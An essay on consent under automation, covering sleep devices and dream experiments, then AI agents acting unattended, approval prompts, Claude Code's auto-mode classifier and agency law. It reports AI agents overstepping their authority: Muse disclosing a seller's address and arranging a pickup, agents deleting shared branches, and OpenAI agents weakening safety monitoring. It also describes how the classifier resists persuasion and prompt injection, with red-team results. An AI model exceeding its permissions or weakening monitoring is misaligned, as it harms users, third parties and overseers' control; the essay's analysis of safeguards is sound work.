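Alarms alone protect sleepers poorly. In 2005 Buckingham and colleagues reported filming 20 children and adolescents with diabetes overnight. The children woke to 29% of individual alarms and 66% of alarm episodes, which counted alarms close together as one. The group later described four people who had seizures from low glucose at night while wearing sensors. Their glucose had been low for at least two hours before the seizures, long enough for a pump to have helped by stopping the insulin.

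Bergenstal and colleagues tested that idea in a 2013 trial with 247 participants, all of whom had an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. In one group, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose reached a preset low. That group had 1.5 low-glucose events per person per week at night, compared with 2.2 in the other group. Fully automated control can also raise the dose. In 2014, Thabit and colleagues reported that 24 adults using it at home overnight spent 13.5 percentage points more of the night in the target glucose range than when they used an ordinary pump with a sensor. Two episodes of severe low glucose occurred during the automated period and none during the other, but the researchers did not attribute them to the algorithm.

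A sleeper who rolls onto her glucose sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and cause a false low reading. If her insulin pump wrongly withholds insulin for an hour, her glucose will probably be too high for a while, but if it wrongly adds insulin, she could have a seizure. So it makes sense to give the pump more freedom to withhold insulin than to add it.

A person's consent to using an insulin pump plausibly covers the silent adjustments it makes while she sleeps, because they serve her own goal and she can review the night's record in the morning. She may have less say over the alarms. Some makers let users turn off most alerts but not the one for dangerously low glucose, which works like a small Ulysses contract, an agreement made in advance to limit one's own later choices.

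An alarm would usually defeat the purpose of sleep apnea treatment, which is supposed to stop the patient from waking again and again. The sleeper's throat repeatedly narrows or closes, and a machine blows air through a mask to hold it open. A self-adjusting machine raises the pressure when airflow weakens and lowers it when breathing is steady, within limits that a clinician sets. A 2019 Cochrane review found that people used self-adjusting machines only about 13 minutes longer a night than fixed-pressure machines.

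Silent adjustment can also cause harm that the patient cannot feel. Adaptive servo-ventilation adjusts its support from breath to breath for people whose brain intermittently stops sending the signal to breathe. In the SERVE-HF trial (Cowie et al., 2015), 1,325 people with heart failure and this form of apnea received usual care with or without the device. The device greatly reduced breathing pauses, but 29.9% of the device group died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 24.0% of the others. ADVENT-HF, a later trial of a different device, found no increase in deaths.

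As with BIS in anesthesia, the number the device controlled looked good while some patients did worse, and their overnight records would not have shown this. Once the results came out, people with heart failure who had agreed to the treatment needed to hear about them and decide again whether to continue it.

### Replaying a memory

In targeted memory reactivation, a person who is awake learns something, such as where a picture of a cat belongs on a screen, while hearing a matching sound. After she falls asleep, electrodes on her scalp show when she has reached the right stage, usually deep non-REM sleep. An experimenter or device then replays the sound, quietly enough not to wake her. In the morning, researchers test her on everything she learned and compare the items whose sounds they replayed with the rest. The headband that played made-up words to sleepers in Italy used this method.

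A meta-analysis, *Promoting memory consolidation during sleep*, combined 91 experiments with a total of 2,004 participants. Replaying material during sleep improved memory for it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for replayed material would be higher than about 61% of scores for other material. The benefit appeared in non-REM sleep but not in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

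The true effect may be smaller. *Reactivating memory, replicating science* (Beitner and Feld, 2026) describes ManyBeds, a project in which more than 13 laboratories are repeating a well-known 2009 experiment with over 600 people. The laboratories were still collecting data in March 2026.

A device that helps sleepers on average can still harm some of them. In *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home* (Göldi and Rasch, 2019), 66 people used an mp3 player to play themselves Dutch words as they slept, for three nights, with nobody monitoring their sleep. Only those who reported no disturbance benefited overall. The method made memory worse in people who said the words themselves had disturbed them.

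*Targeted memory reactivation during sleep can induce forgetting of overlapping memories* describes a different risk, which is forgetting. The researchers told their 39 participants that the experiment was about memory and sleep, but not that they would play words during the night. They excluded from the analysis two people who woke up and realized that sounds were playing. A participant could therefore have lost part of a memory without knowing that anyone had tried to change it.

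### Sounds timed to slow waves

Slow-wave stimulation times sounds to brain activity in deep sleep, when large groups of brain cells become active and quiet together about once every one or two seconds. The device detects these waves and plays a short burst of noise as a wave approaches its peak. This is meant to enlarge the following waves and the faster bursts of brain activity that accompany memory storage. The sleeper doesn't need to have learned any association with the noise.

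Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023), in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, combined 12 studies in which 206 people learned word pairs and then slept with and without sounds played to them. Their model's estimate of the benefit fell steadily from 0.99 standard deviations in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021, meaning that by 2021 people remembered less after a night with sounds. No study feature they examined explained the decline. In one of the studies, the sounds enlarged the brain waves but did not improve memory.

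The memory test was also very unreliable. A person's overnight retention score on one occasion barely predicted their score on another (the estimated correlation was 0.01). Someone who buys a headband is therefore unlikely to learn whether it works from what she remembers in the morning. Baldassarri, Bergamo and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Closed‐Loop Auditory Stimulation on Memory Consolidation and Sleep Physiology*, note that the few studies of the technique outside the laboratory have had inconsistent findings.

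### "Remember to think of a tree"

Dormio, a device from the MIT Media Lab worn on the hand, is designed to influence dreams. It uses fixed thresholds for changes in heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity to detect when the wearer is falling asleep. One to five minutes later, a recorded voice wakes her and asks what was going through her mind. The voice then tells her to think of a chosen theme, and she drifts off again.

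*Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 49 people spent 45 minutes either napping or resting awake. The researchers asked half of each group to think of a tree and the other half to observe their thoughts. Nappers prompted to think of a tree mentioned trees in an average of 70% of their reports, compared with 1.4% for the other nappers. The prompted nappers also did better than the other nappers on three creativity tasks, by about 1.4 standard deviations according to a rough calculation from the published averages. That is a very large difference, but the two groups had only 13 and 12 people, and small studies often exaggerate effects. All three tasks also involved trees, and eight of the 13 prompted nappers used ideas from their naps in the story they wrote.

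A prompted dream theme can return after the prompts stop. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content* (Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study in which all 11 nappers dreamed of trees as they fell asleep. Eight reached REM sleep, and four of them reported a tree in their first REM dream, an average of 24 minutes after their last report from sleep onset. The study had no control group, although people rarely dream of trees without a prompt.

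*Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Northwestern University to steer dreams toward a problem. The researchers recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming. Each participant failed to solve several puzzles, each with its own soundtrack. The researchers then played half of the soundtracks during REM sleep.

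Participants dreamed more often about the puzzles whose soundtracks had played. In the morning they solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17% of the others, but the dreams may not have caused this difference, because people may dream more about puzzles they are close to solving. Comparing the puzzles randomly chosen for replay with the rest is a fairer test. Participants solved 30% of the replayed puzzles and 22% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Replay seemed to help the 12 people whose dreams it had influenced, but the researchers came up with that comparison after seeing the data.

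### Replaying trauma

Lewis and Abdellahi (2026), in *Could sleep engineering be used to combat PTSD and depression?*, propose turning these methods into treatments. The best-tested approach plays a sound from a therapy session while the patient is in non-REM sleep, to strengthen what they learned in the session. It has improved results for people with post-traumatic stress disorder and people with nightmares.

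Researchers have also suggested using non-REM sleep to add positive associations to a bad memory, or replaying cues to the memory itself during REM sleep. During REM sleep the brain has almost no norepinephrine, a chemical involved in physical arousal, so the memory might return without the usual fear and gradually lose its force. No one has yet tested either idea in patients. The evidence for the REM method is also hard to interpret. As *Disarming emotional memories using targeted memory reactivation during rapid eye movement sleep* acknowledges, the experiment played only sounds linked to a memory, so the brain responses it recorded may have been to sound alone.

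For depression, the proposal is to replay cues to happy memories night after night so that these memories crowd out unhappy ones. This assumes that depressed people replay too many negative memories in their sleep, which Lewis and Abdellahi present as speculation. They want to test this assumption with a machine-learning classifier. Unlike the rules in Dormio, it learns from recorded brain activity to tell whether a replayed memory is negative or neutral.

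They name serious risks. The sounds might strengthen a negative memory by mistake, or set off nightmares in someone with PTSD. Strengthening selected memories over many nights could distort a person's general understanding of the world, and might trigger illness in someone at risk of schizophrenia. Changes in the brain can continue to develop for at least ten days after a single night of replay, so a patient who stops may not have felt the full effect yet.

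A patient can reasonably agree to hear a sound from a helpful therapy session while she sleeps, but agreeing to have the trauma itself replayed is a much bigger decision. A therapist in a clinic would see her distress and could stop the replay, while a headband at home might detect only that she had moved.

### What did the sleeper agree to?

In February 2021, shortly before the Super Bowl, the brewer Molson Coors invited people to watch a short film of mountains, waterfalls and its drinks before bed, then play an eight-hour soundtrack while they slept. Coors offered to put its advertisement in people's dreams because a rival had exclusive rights to advertise beer during the game. It also offered free or discounted drinks. The magazine *Science* reported that the company's own test had 18 participants, 12 of them paid actors, and that five of the 18 had dreamed of Coors products.

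In June, about 40 sleep and dream researchers called for new rules on such advertising in an open letter by Robert Stickgold, Antonio Zadra and Adam Haar. They worried less about people who choose to play a beer soundtrack than about smart speakers, which could play advertisements to sleepers who have not agreed and will not remember. They cited an experiment in which smokers smelled cigarettes together with rotten odors while asleep. The participants smoked about 30% less over the following week, though they did not remember the smells.

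That experiment involved people who wanted to quit smoking, and it does not show that playing sounds to sleeping people can get them to buy beer. Memory reactivation works only if the person has already linked a sound to something, but advertisers spend large sums getting people to link jingles to products. No one knows whether playing a jingle at night would change what people buy, but a company should not test this on people who never agreed to it.

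In *A Dream Engineering Ethic*, published by the MIT Media Lab, Horowitz, Maes and Carr promise not to help incubate dreams that people "do not expressly ask for and give consent to dream". The Coors volunteers arguably met this standard, since they knew the brand and pressed play themselves. The tree experiments meet it less clearly, because the researchers told participants that the study was about rest and cognitive flexibility, and nobody had asked to dream of trees. But participants heard each prompt while awake and could ignore it, and an unwanted dream about a tree is unlikely to upset anyone. The rule matters more when the sound plays during sleep, or when whoever chose the theme profits from it.

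A person can ask for a theme but cannot choose the whole dream. One participant in the pilot study dreamed that ice was about to kill somebody when tree vines appeared. *Dream engineering* (Carr, Haar and colleagues, 2020) describes a sleeper who heard beeps during a dream about a supermarket and took them for phone messages telling her to "buy some biscuits". A patient who asks for a peaceful lake should know before she agrees that she might dream of drowning in it.

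The sleeper may also forget a dream and still be affected by it the next day. In the puzzle experiment, participants sometimes signaled from a dream that they were working on a puzzle, then did not report dreaming about it when they woke. This happened with six puzzles, and participants solved four of them the next morning. Six puzzles are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason not to assume that a forgotten dream has no effect.

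Researchers can tell participants about the sounds in advance. In another Northwestern study, *Investigating dreams by strategically presenting sounds during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might softly play sounds during the night to see how these affected their dreams. The sounds still shifted the dreams toward the task linked to them. If participants must not know which night has sounds, researchers can still tell them that some nights will. Companies that sell such devices have even less excuse for secrecy. Buyers should know what the device will play, who chose the sounds and what they are supposed to change.

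### Can a sleeper say stop?

A sleeper can wake up and take off the headband, but experimenters try hard not to wake her. In the puzzle study, they began at the lowest volume participants could detect and turned the sound down at any sign of waking. This protects her sleep but also removes her most obvious chance to object. Because the sound pauses only when she stirs, it can keep affecting her memory in a way she would hate as long as she sleeps through it.

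Some dreamers can answer questions. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly et al., 2021) reports tests of 36 people in four laboratories. Experimenters asked lucid dreamers simple questions, such as what 8 minus 6 is, and the dreamers replied by moving their eyes or tensing muscles in their faces. Six people correctly answered 29 of the 158 questions asked during lucid dreams that the sleeper had confirmed with a signal.

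| Response | Share of questions | If the question had been "May we continue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18.4% | Probably a real answer |
| Wrong answer | 3.2% | Perhaps the opposite of what the dreamer wanted |
| Unclear signal | 17.7% | No usable answer |
| No response | 60.8% | No usable answer |

Five of the 34 clear answers were wrong, or about one in seven. The experimenters could spot these mistakes because they knew the answer to 8 minus 6, but they could not have checked an answer to "May we continue?" that way. The figures also describe people who were already in lucid dreams, which most sleepers never have in a laboratory. Even among the frequent lucid dreamers in the puzzle study, only six of the 20 participants had a lucid dream and confirmed it with a signal.

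A "yes" given in a dream should not count as new consent. A dreamer who can answer a subtraction problem may still not know where she is or who is asking. She might think the question came from a shop assistant in the supermarket she is dreaming about. She also may not remember her answer, so she could not correct it later.

A "no" is different because little is lost by stopping the sounds, as with the half-awake sleeper and her headband, so even an unclear signal is a good enough reason to stop. The sleeper could agree on a signal before going to bed, such as two quick eye movements from left to right, so that she decides while awake that it means stop. Greenwood (2026), in *The New Science of Dreaming*, describes a similar arrangement at a recent session with Konkoly, where she was to answer flashes of light by moving her cheek. Most sleepers will never give such a signal, so silence cannot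 mean that they agree.

A device that regulates the body cannot always stop safely. People with sleep apnea sometimes pull off their masks at night and don't remember it. That might be a refusal, or just a reaction to an itchy strap. The machine should not force air on someone who has removed the mask, but she can decide beforehand whether an alarm should wake her if she does. Once awake, she can put the mask back on or leave it off.

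### The other side of the bed

An alarm on the nightstand can also wake anyone else in the bed. The woman with diabetes may want this, because her husband can bring her juice if she sleeps through it. He should agree to do this and to how often the alarm may wake him. If he is traveling or has started wearing earplugs, she needs to know before she relies on him.

When a woman uses a device that plays sounds or releases scents during sleep to strengthen her memory of what she studied, it doesn't help the man sleeping in the same room. A made-up word probably won't revive a memory in him if he never learned it, but it can still disturb his sleep. A familiar song or jingle might mean something to both of them, and a scent spreads through the whole room. Her consent covers only her own sleep, so he is entitled to refuse sounds and smells that reach him. She can then use earphones, or sleep in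 another room on nights when she wants to use the device.

A partner with access to the bedroom speaker could also play recordings to the sleeper every night, perhaps meaning to help them stop smoking or forget an old relationship. Sharing a bed does not give anyone permission to do that. The device should not play the recordings unless the sleeper asked for them while awake.

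## Who approves an agent's actions while its user is away?

When a message arrives at three in the morning, an email agent whose user has told it to handle routine requests can answer it, leave it until breakfast, or wake her with a phone alert. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which describes an action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Prompts work badly even when the user is at her desk, and she can't answer them while she is asleep. Some companies now have software approve actions in the user's place.

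### Scheduled, long-running and proactive agents

Background agents differ in how much the user decides before she leaves. A scheduled agent runs at set times or in response to an event, such as a new message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes one, since replaced by ChatGPT Work, that could repeat a finished task every day, week or month. Someone who scheduled a task this way had chosen the task and the time, and had already seen the agent do it once.

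A long-running agent works for hours toward a single goal. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents built on the programming tool Claude Code run research overnight and leave finished changes for engineers to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agents choose most of the steps toward the goal the engineers set.

A proactive agent also looks for things to do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes an early version that drew on the user's chats and connected apps, such as a calendar, to do research without being asked and report what it found. A year later the company launched Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. One example in OpenAI's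 *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is a dot that notices an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal, a task the user may never have thought of or approved.

Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, combines all three ways of working. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta engineer Sheasha (2026) explains that each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, where it can run scheduled jobs, start other agents to help it and write its own connections to new services. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended during development "didn't always work out as planned".

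### What Dots and Muse may do without asking

Users of Dots set goals and define what the agents may do on their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls these settings Custom Rules and describes a separate check before a dot acts. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy on its own but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, and that Dots can now sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

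A user can also approve more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices for connected apps. The user can refuse an action, allow it once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. For some personal accounts, she can choose "Always allow", which stops ChatGPT from asking about the actions it covers. This option is not available for actions that need extra safety review.

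In a workplace, the person who decides when an agent must ask for approval may not be the person it works for. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says actions that change something require human approval by default, but the agent's builder can alter this default. A colleague who relies on the agent should know whether the builder has altered it.

Muse can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app, but it needs her approval to buy one. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that she must approve each purchase separately, even if she has already connected the store and saved a payment method. All of Muse's communication with the outside world also passes through a program called the Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. Muse never handles the user's real passwords.

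These protections are strongest where money or passwords are at stake. They did less to protect Matt Robb, a Toronto man who used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. Meta began an investigation, and at the time it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

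According to Robb, a standing setting for Marketplace messages had allowed Muse to arrange the pickup. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) says that he expected Muse to ask him again before a visit. He was out when the buyer arrived, though Muse had suggested in its message that he was home. Requiring approval at checkout could not have helped, because Robb was selling. He had agreed to let Muse answer messages, but this probably did not cover telling a stranger where he lived. If Meta's setting did cover that, its wording probably gave him little idea of what he was agreeing to.

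On the help page for its retired agent, OpenAI warned users against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." The mailbox owner's instruction, "handle routine requests", is only a little better, because the agent still has to work out which messages to leave alone.

### Clicking "approve"

The best evidence on approval prompts comes from Claude Code. It can edit files, run commands and change systems that other people use, and for a long time it asked the programmer before taking most of these actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks.

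The difference between the approval rates for plans and commands suggests that people engage more with a plan, which describes something they care about and arrives once, than with the fortieth request to run a command. The 97% approval rate for commands does not prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

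Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

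| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Asking the user to approve commands as well would therefore have added very little to a working check in this study.

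Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more requests, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. Some may not have understood what they were reading, or may have assumed that the agent knew what it was doing.

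The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own work is at risk might read more carefully, although she might also trust a tool she has used every day for months. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the prompts, since people get more done with an agent that doesn't interrupt them. Even with these limitations, the gap is so wide that it would probably remain for commands as obvious as the ones in the study. The study provides much less evidence about borderline cases, where a person who knows the project might do better than a model.

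Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A model graded the harm, and because users had chosen which mode to work in, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

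All these figures describe people who were present. If the mailbox owner's agent sent prompts overnight, she would either find a stalled task in the morning or tap "allow" half asleep. She would do better to read a plan before bed, in which the agent might confirm existing appointments, decline sales calls and leave anything about money for her. One plan cannot cover every message, but she is much more likely to read it properly than a prompt at three in the morning.

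### A model as the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI has a similar option. Its *Permission modes* describes settings in which ChatGPT asks the user for additional access, has an automated reviewer decide, or works with full access and no approval. It warns that the reviewer can make mistakes.

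Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check worked in March 2026. Simple rules allowed the agent to read files and search text, which changes nothing, and to edit files inside the project folder, where the user could review the edits later. The rules also allowed actions the user had specifically permitted, but auto mode suspended any permission broad enough to let almost every command through.

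Everything else goes to a classifier, in this case a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier receives what the user has written and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already agreed. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions in them to take control of an agent, a technique called prompt injection.

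The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again more carefully. It checks the action against more than 20 rules about things like destroying data or sending it outside the project, looks for exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorized it. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

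When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If the run is unattended, the program ends it. Stopping midway would be dangerous for a propofol pump, but most software tasks can wait. A half-finished change to a live database may be an exception.

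Anthropic tested both the quick filter and the full check.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions it wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions it missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data it missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The full check missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions in the test. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

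The full check, which adds a careful second look, raises far fewer false alarms than the quick filter but lets more dangerous actions through. An agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions with the quick filter and about 5,000 with the full check. A programmer who wants her task finished by morning would reasonably choose the full check. The mailbox owner might prefer the quick filter, because a reply held back by mistake takes her only a minute to deal with in the morning.

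Anthropic has strengthened the check since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and after improvements the check missed 7% of them, down from 12%. In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions where agents would read them. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with that company's automated reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time the results came out. The test also provides little evidence about Anthropic's check, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

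### "Clean up old branches"

A software project can have many branches, or separate lines of work. Programmers keep some on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

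None of the simple rules would allow this command, so it would go to the classifier. Deleting shared branches is destructive and hard to undo, so it matches a block rule, and no exception applies. The user asked for a cleanup, but she didn't mention the server or say how old a branch had to be, and she may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Because it isn't clear that she authorized the deletion, the classifier should block the command. The agent can show her the list of branches and ask, or wait until morning if she is asleep. If she had named four branches and asked the agent to delete them from the server, her request would probably have authorized the same kind of command.

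The check sometimes misses dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to the action. The table shows two examples of this mistake and two similar cases that the check should catch or did catch.

| What the user had said or done | What the agent tried to do | Why this goes too far | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
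| Asked it to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code | Overwrite the history of the code on the server | Tidying a change does not mean erasing its history | Can miss this |
| Approved a similar action earlier | Do it again without asking | One approval does not cover every later case | Can miss this |
| Said "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the closest name | It might be somebody else's job | Should block this |
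| Asked for read-only access to billing | Create a role with full control of the account | The role allows far more than she asked for | Blocked this |

Like the surgeon who finds a cyst during an appendectomy, the classifier must judge how far consent extends. In these misses, it finds real evidence that the user agreed to something but doesn't check how much that agreement covers. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

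Agents can make this mistake too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Email makes the classifier's job harder because the meaning of a reply often depends on the message it answers. If an agent wants to send "Yes, that's fine" on behalf of the mailbox owner, the reply is routine when her dentist has asked to move an appointment by half an hour, but it could cost her thousands of dollars when her landlord has proposed a higher rent. A classifier that receives only her instruction and the proposed reply cannot tell these cases apart. Anthropic says its classifier rarely needs the material it leaves out, which is plausible for code, where a command's effect is usually clear from its text, but less so for email.

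Showing the classifier the landlord's message would solve this problem, but a dishonest sender could then write a message designed to influence the classifier's decision. One compromise would be to give the classifier only a few facts about the message, such as who sent it and whether it concerns money. Another would be to make the agent write replies that are much easier to judge because they can be understood on their own, such as "Yes, I accept the new rent of $2,400."

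### Predicting what the user would allow

Some researchers want software to learn what each user would permit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which information it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other subjects. The researchers then built a system that predicts these decisions, using a language model given the person's own earlier choices and a second method based on what similar people chose.

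The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers counted only high-confidence predictions, but this left many decisions without a prediction. For a person with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding the person's choices from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. A short history helped this much because people's choices were fairly consistent within the same kind of situation.

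At 85.1% accuracy, an agent that made ten such decisions overnight would get one or two wrong on average. The harm depends on the type of mistake. The user can add a wrongly withheld frequent-flyer number in the morning, but she can't take back medical history that the agent wrongly sent to a travel site.

The people in the study also had trouble setting permissions that suited them, often allowing too much or too little. A system that learns from their choices may also learn their mistakes. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such a system. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would be 97% accurate but would never stop a dangerous command. Designers should train the system on choices people made carefully, and test it separately on the requests they would most want to refuse.

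Even a perfect prediction of what a user would approve is not permission, and neither is presumed or hypothetical consent. Wu and colleagues can reply that an agent needs too many pieces of information for the user to approve each one, and that people dislike constant requests. Both points are true, and they are good reasons to let the user choose a system that predicts her decisions. If she turns it on knowing roughly how often it is wrong, and keeps her medical and financial records out of its reach, she has consented to having her decisions predicted within those limits.

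An agent can also use a prediction of the user's answer to decide when to ask her, without treating the prediction as her agreement. It can drop the idea if the system predicts with high confidence that she would refuse, and wait for her if the prediction is uncertain.

### People who never authorized the agent

The buyer who came for Robb's keyboard waited about 20 minutes and left without it. Robb had at least chosen to use Muse and had turned on a setting. The buyer had only read a message suggesting that the seller was at home, and made the trip because of it.

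An agent doesn't need the recipient's consent to send a message, since people often write to each other without permission. But the recipient may act on the message. A human assistant who told a buyer "he's in" without checking would be at fault, and Muse doing so is no better. The agent could have told the buyer that it was arranging the sale for Robb and that he still had to confirm the time.

Robb could not have consented for the buyer, just as a woman who wants sounds played at night cannot consent for the man sleeping beside her. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. The organizer can authorize the dot to suggest a swap, but only the volunteer can agree to work on Sunday instead of Saturday.

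Other people's information raises a similar problem. While looking for something else in a user's mailbox, an agent may come across a message from a friend about his illness. The user can let the agent read her mail, as she could a secretary, but her permission doesn't entitle it to tell anyone else about the friend's illness. A system that predicts how freely she shares her own medical details would be little help in deciding what to do with her friend's.

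Claude Code's block rules give some protection to people other than the user because they cover shared resources and jobs the agent did not create. A personal agent needs similar rules. While its user is away, it could hold any message that gives out a home address, commits someone to be somewhere or passes on another person's private information. Robb would then have had one unsent message on his phone, and the buyer would have stayed home until he answered it.

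## What should a standing authorization contain, and when should it lapse?

Matt Robb let Muse answer his Marketplace messages and found out afterward how much that setting covered. The setting was a standing authorization, which is permission to take future actions of a stated kind without asking each time. People gave such permission to lawyers, brokers and relatives long before software could use it, so the law already has rules about what it covers and when it ends.

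### Human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out general US rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants the action, based on what the principal has communicated. Open Casebook quotes a related rule that extends this authority to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Someone who agrees to sell a friend's car can therefore advertise it without asking, but probably can't accept a motorcycle in exchange.

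Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. If a man asks his brother to buy him a ladder at Saturday's auction, and the brother hears on Friday that the man already has one, the brother's authority to buy it ends then, because he should conclude that the man no longer wants it.

Under the previous Restatement, a principal's incapacity generally had the same effect as death for as long as it lasted, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* Death normally ended the agent's authority even if the agent hadn't heard about it. Meiklejohn argues in the *Indiana Law Journal* that an agent should have no authority if the principal can't understand what the agent does and approve or disapprove of it. Taken literally, this reasoning would suspend a stockbroker's authority whenever a client had surgery.

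Under the 2006 rules, incapacity still ends the agent's authority, but only once the agent has notice that it is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A few hours under anesthetic meet neither condition, so the broker can keep working.

A written document can change this default by letting an agent's authority continue after the principal loses capacity, or begin only then. A power of attorney that continues is called durable. Under the Virginia Code, the principal's incapacity ends a power of attorney only if it is not durable. Under New Hampshire's statute, an agent's authority doesn't lapse merely because time has passed, unless the document provides otherwise.

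That default makes sense for a daughter who pays her father's bills after he develops dementia. She can see how he is, she owes him a legal duty of loyalty, and it would be cruel to require him to sign again every year when he no longer can. The default suits software poorly. In this body of law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone, so the rules apply to an email agent only by analogy, and the email agent may not detect that its user's circumstances have changed. Its authority should normally end on a fixed date unless the user renews it.

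### Contracts that nobody read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version of Section 14, published as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did. A program and a person can also form a contract.

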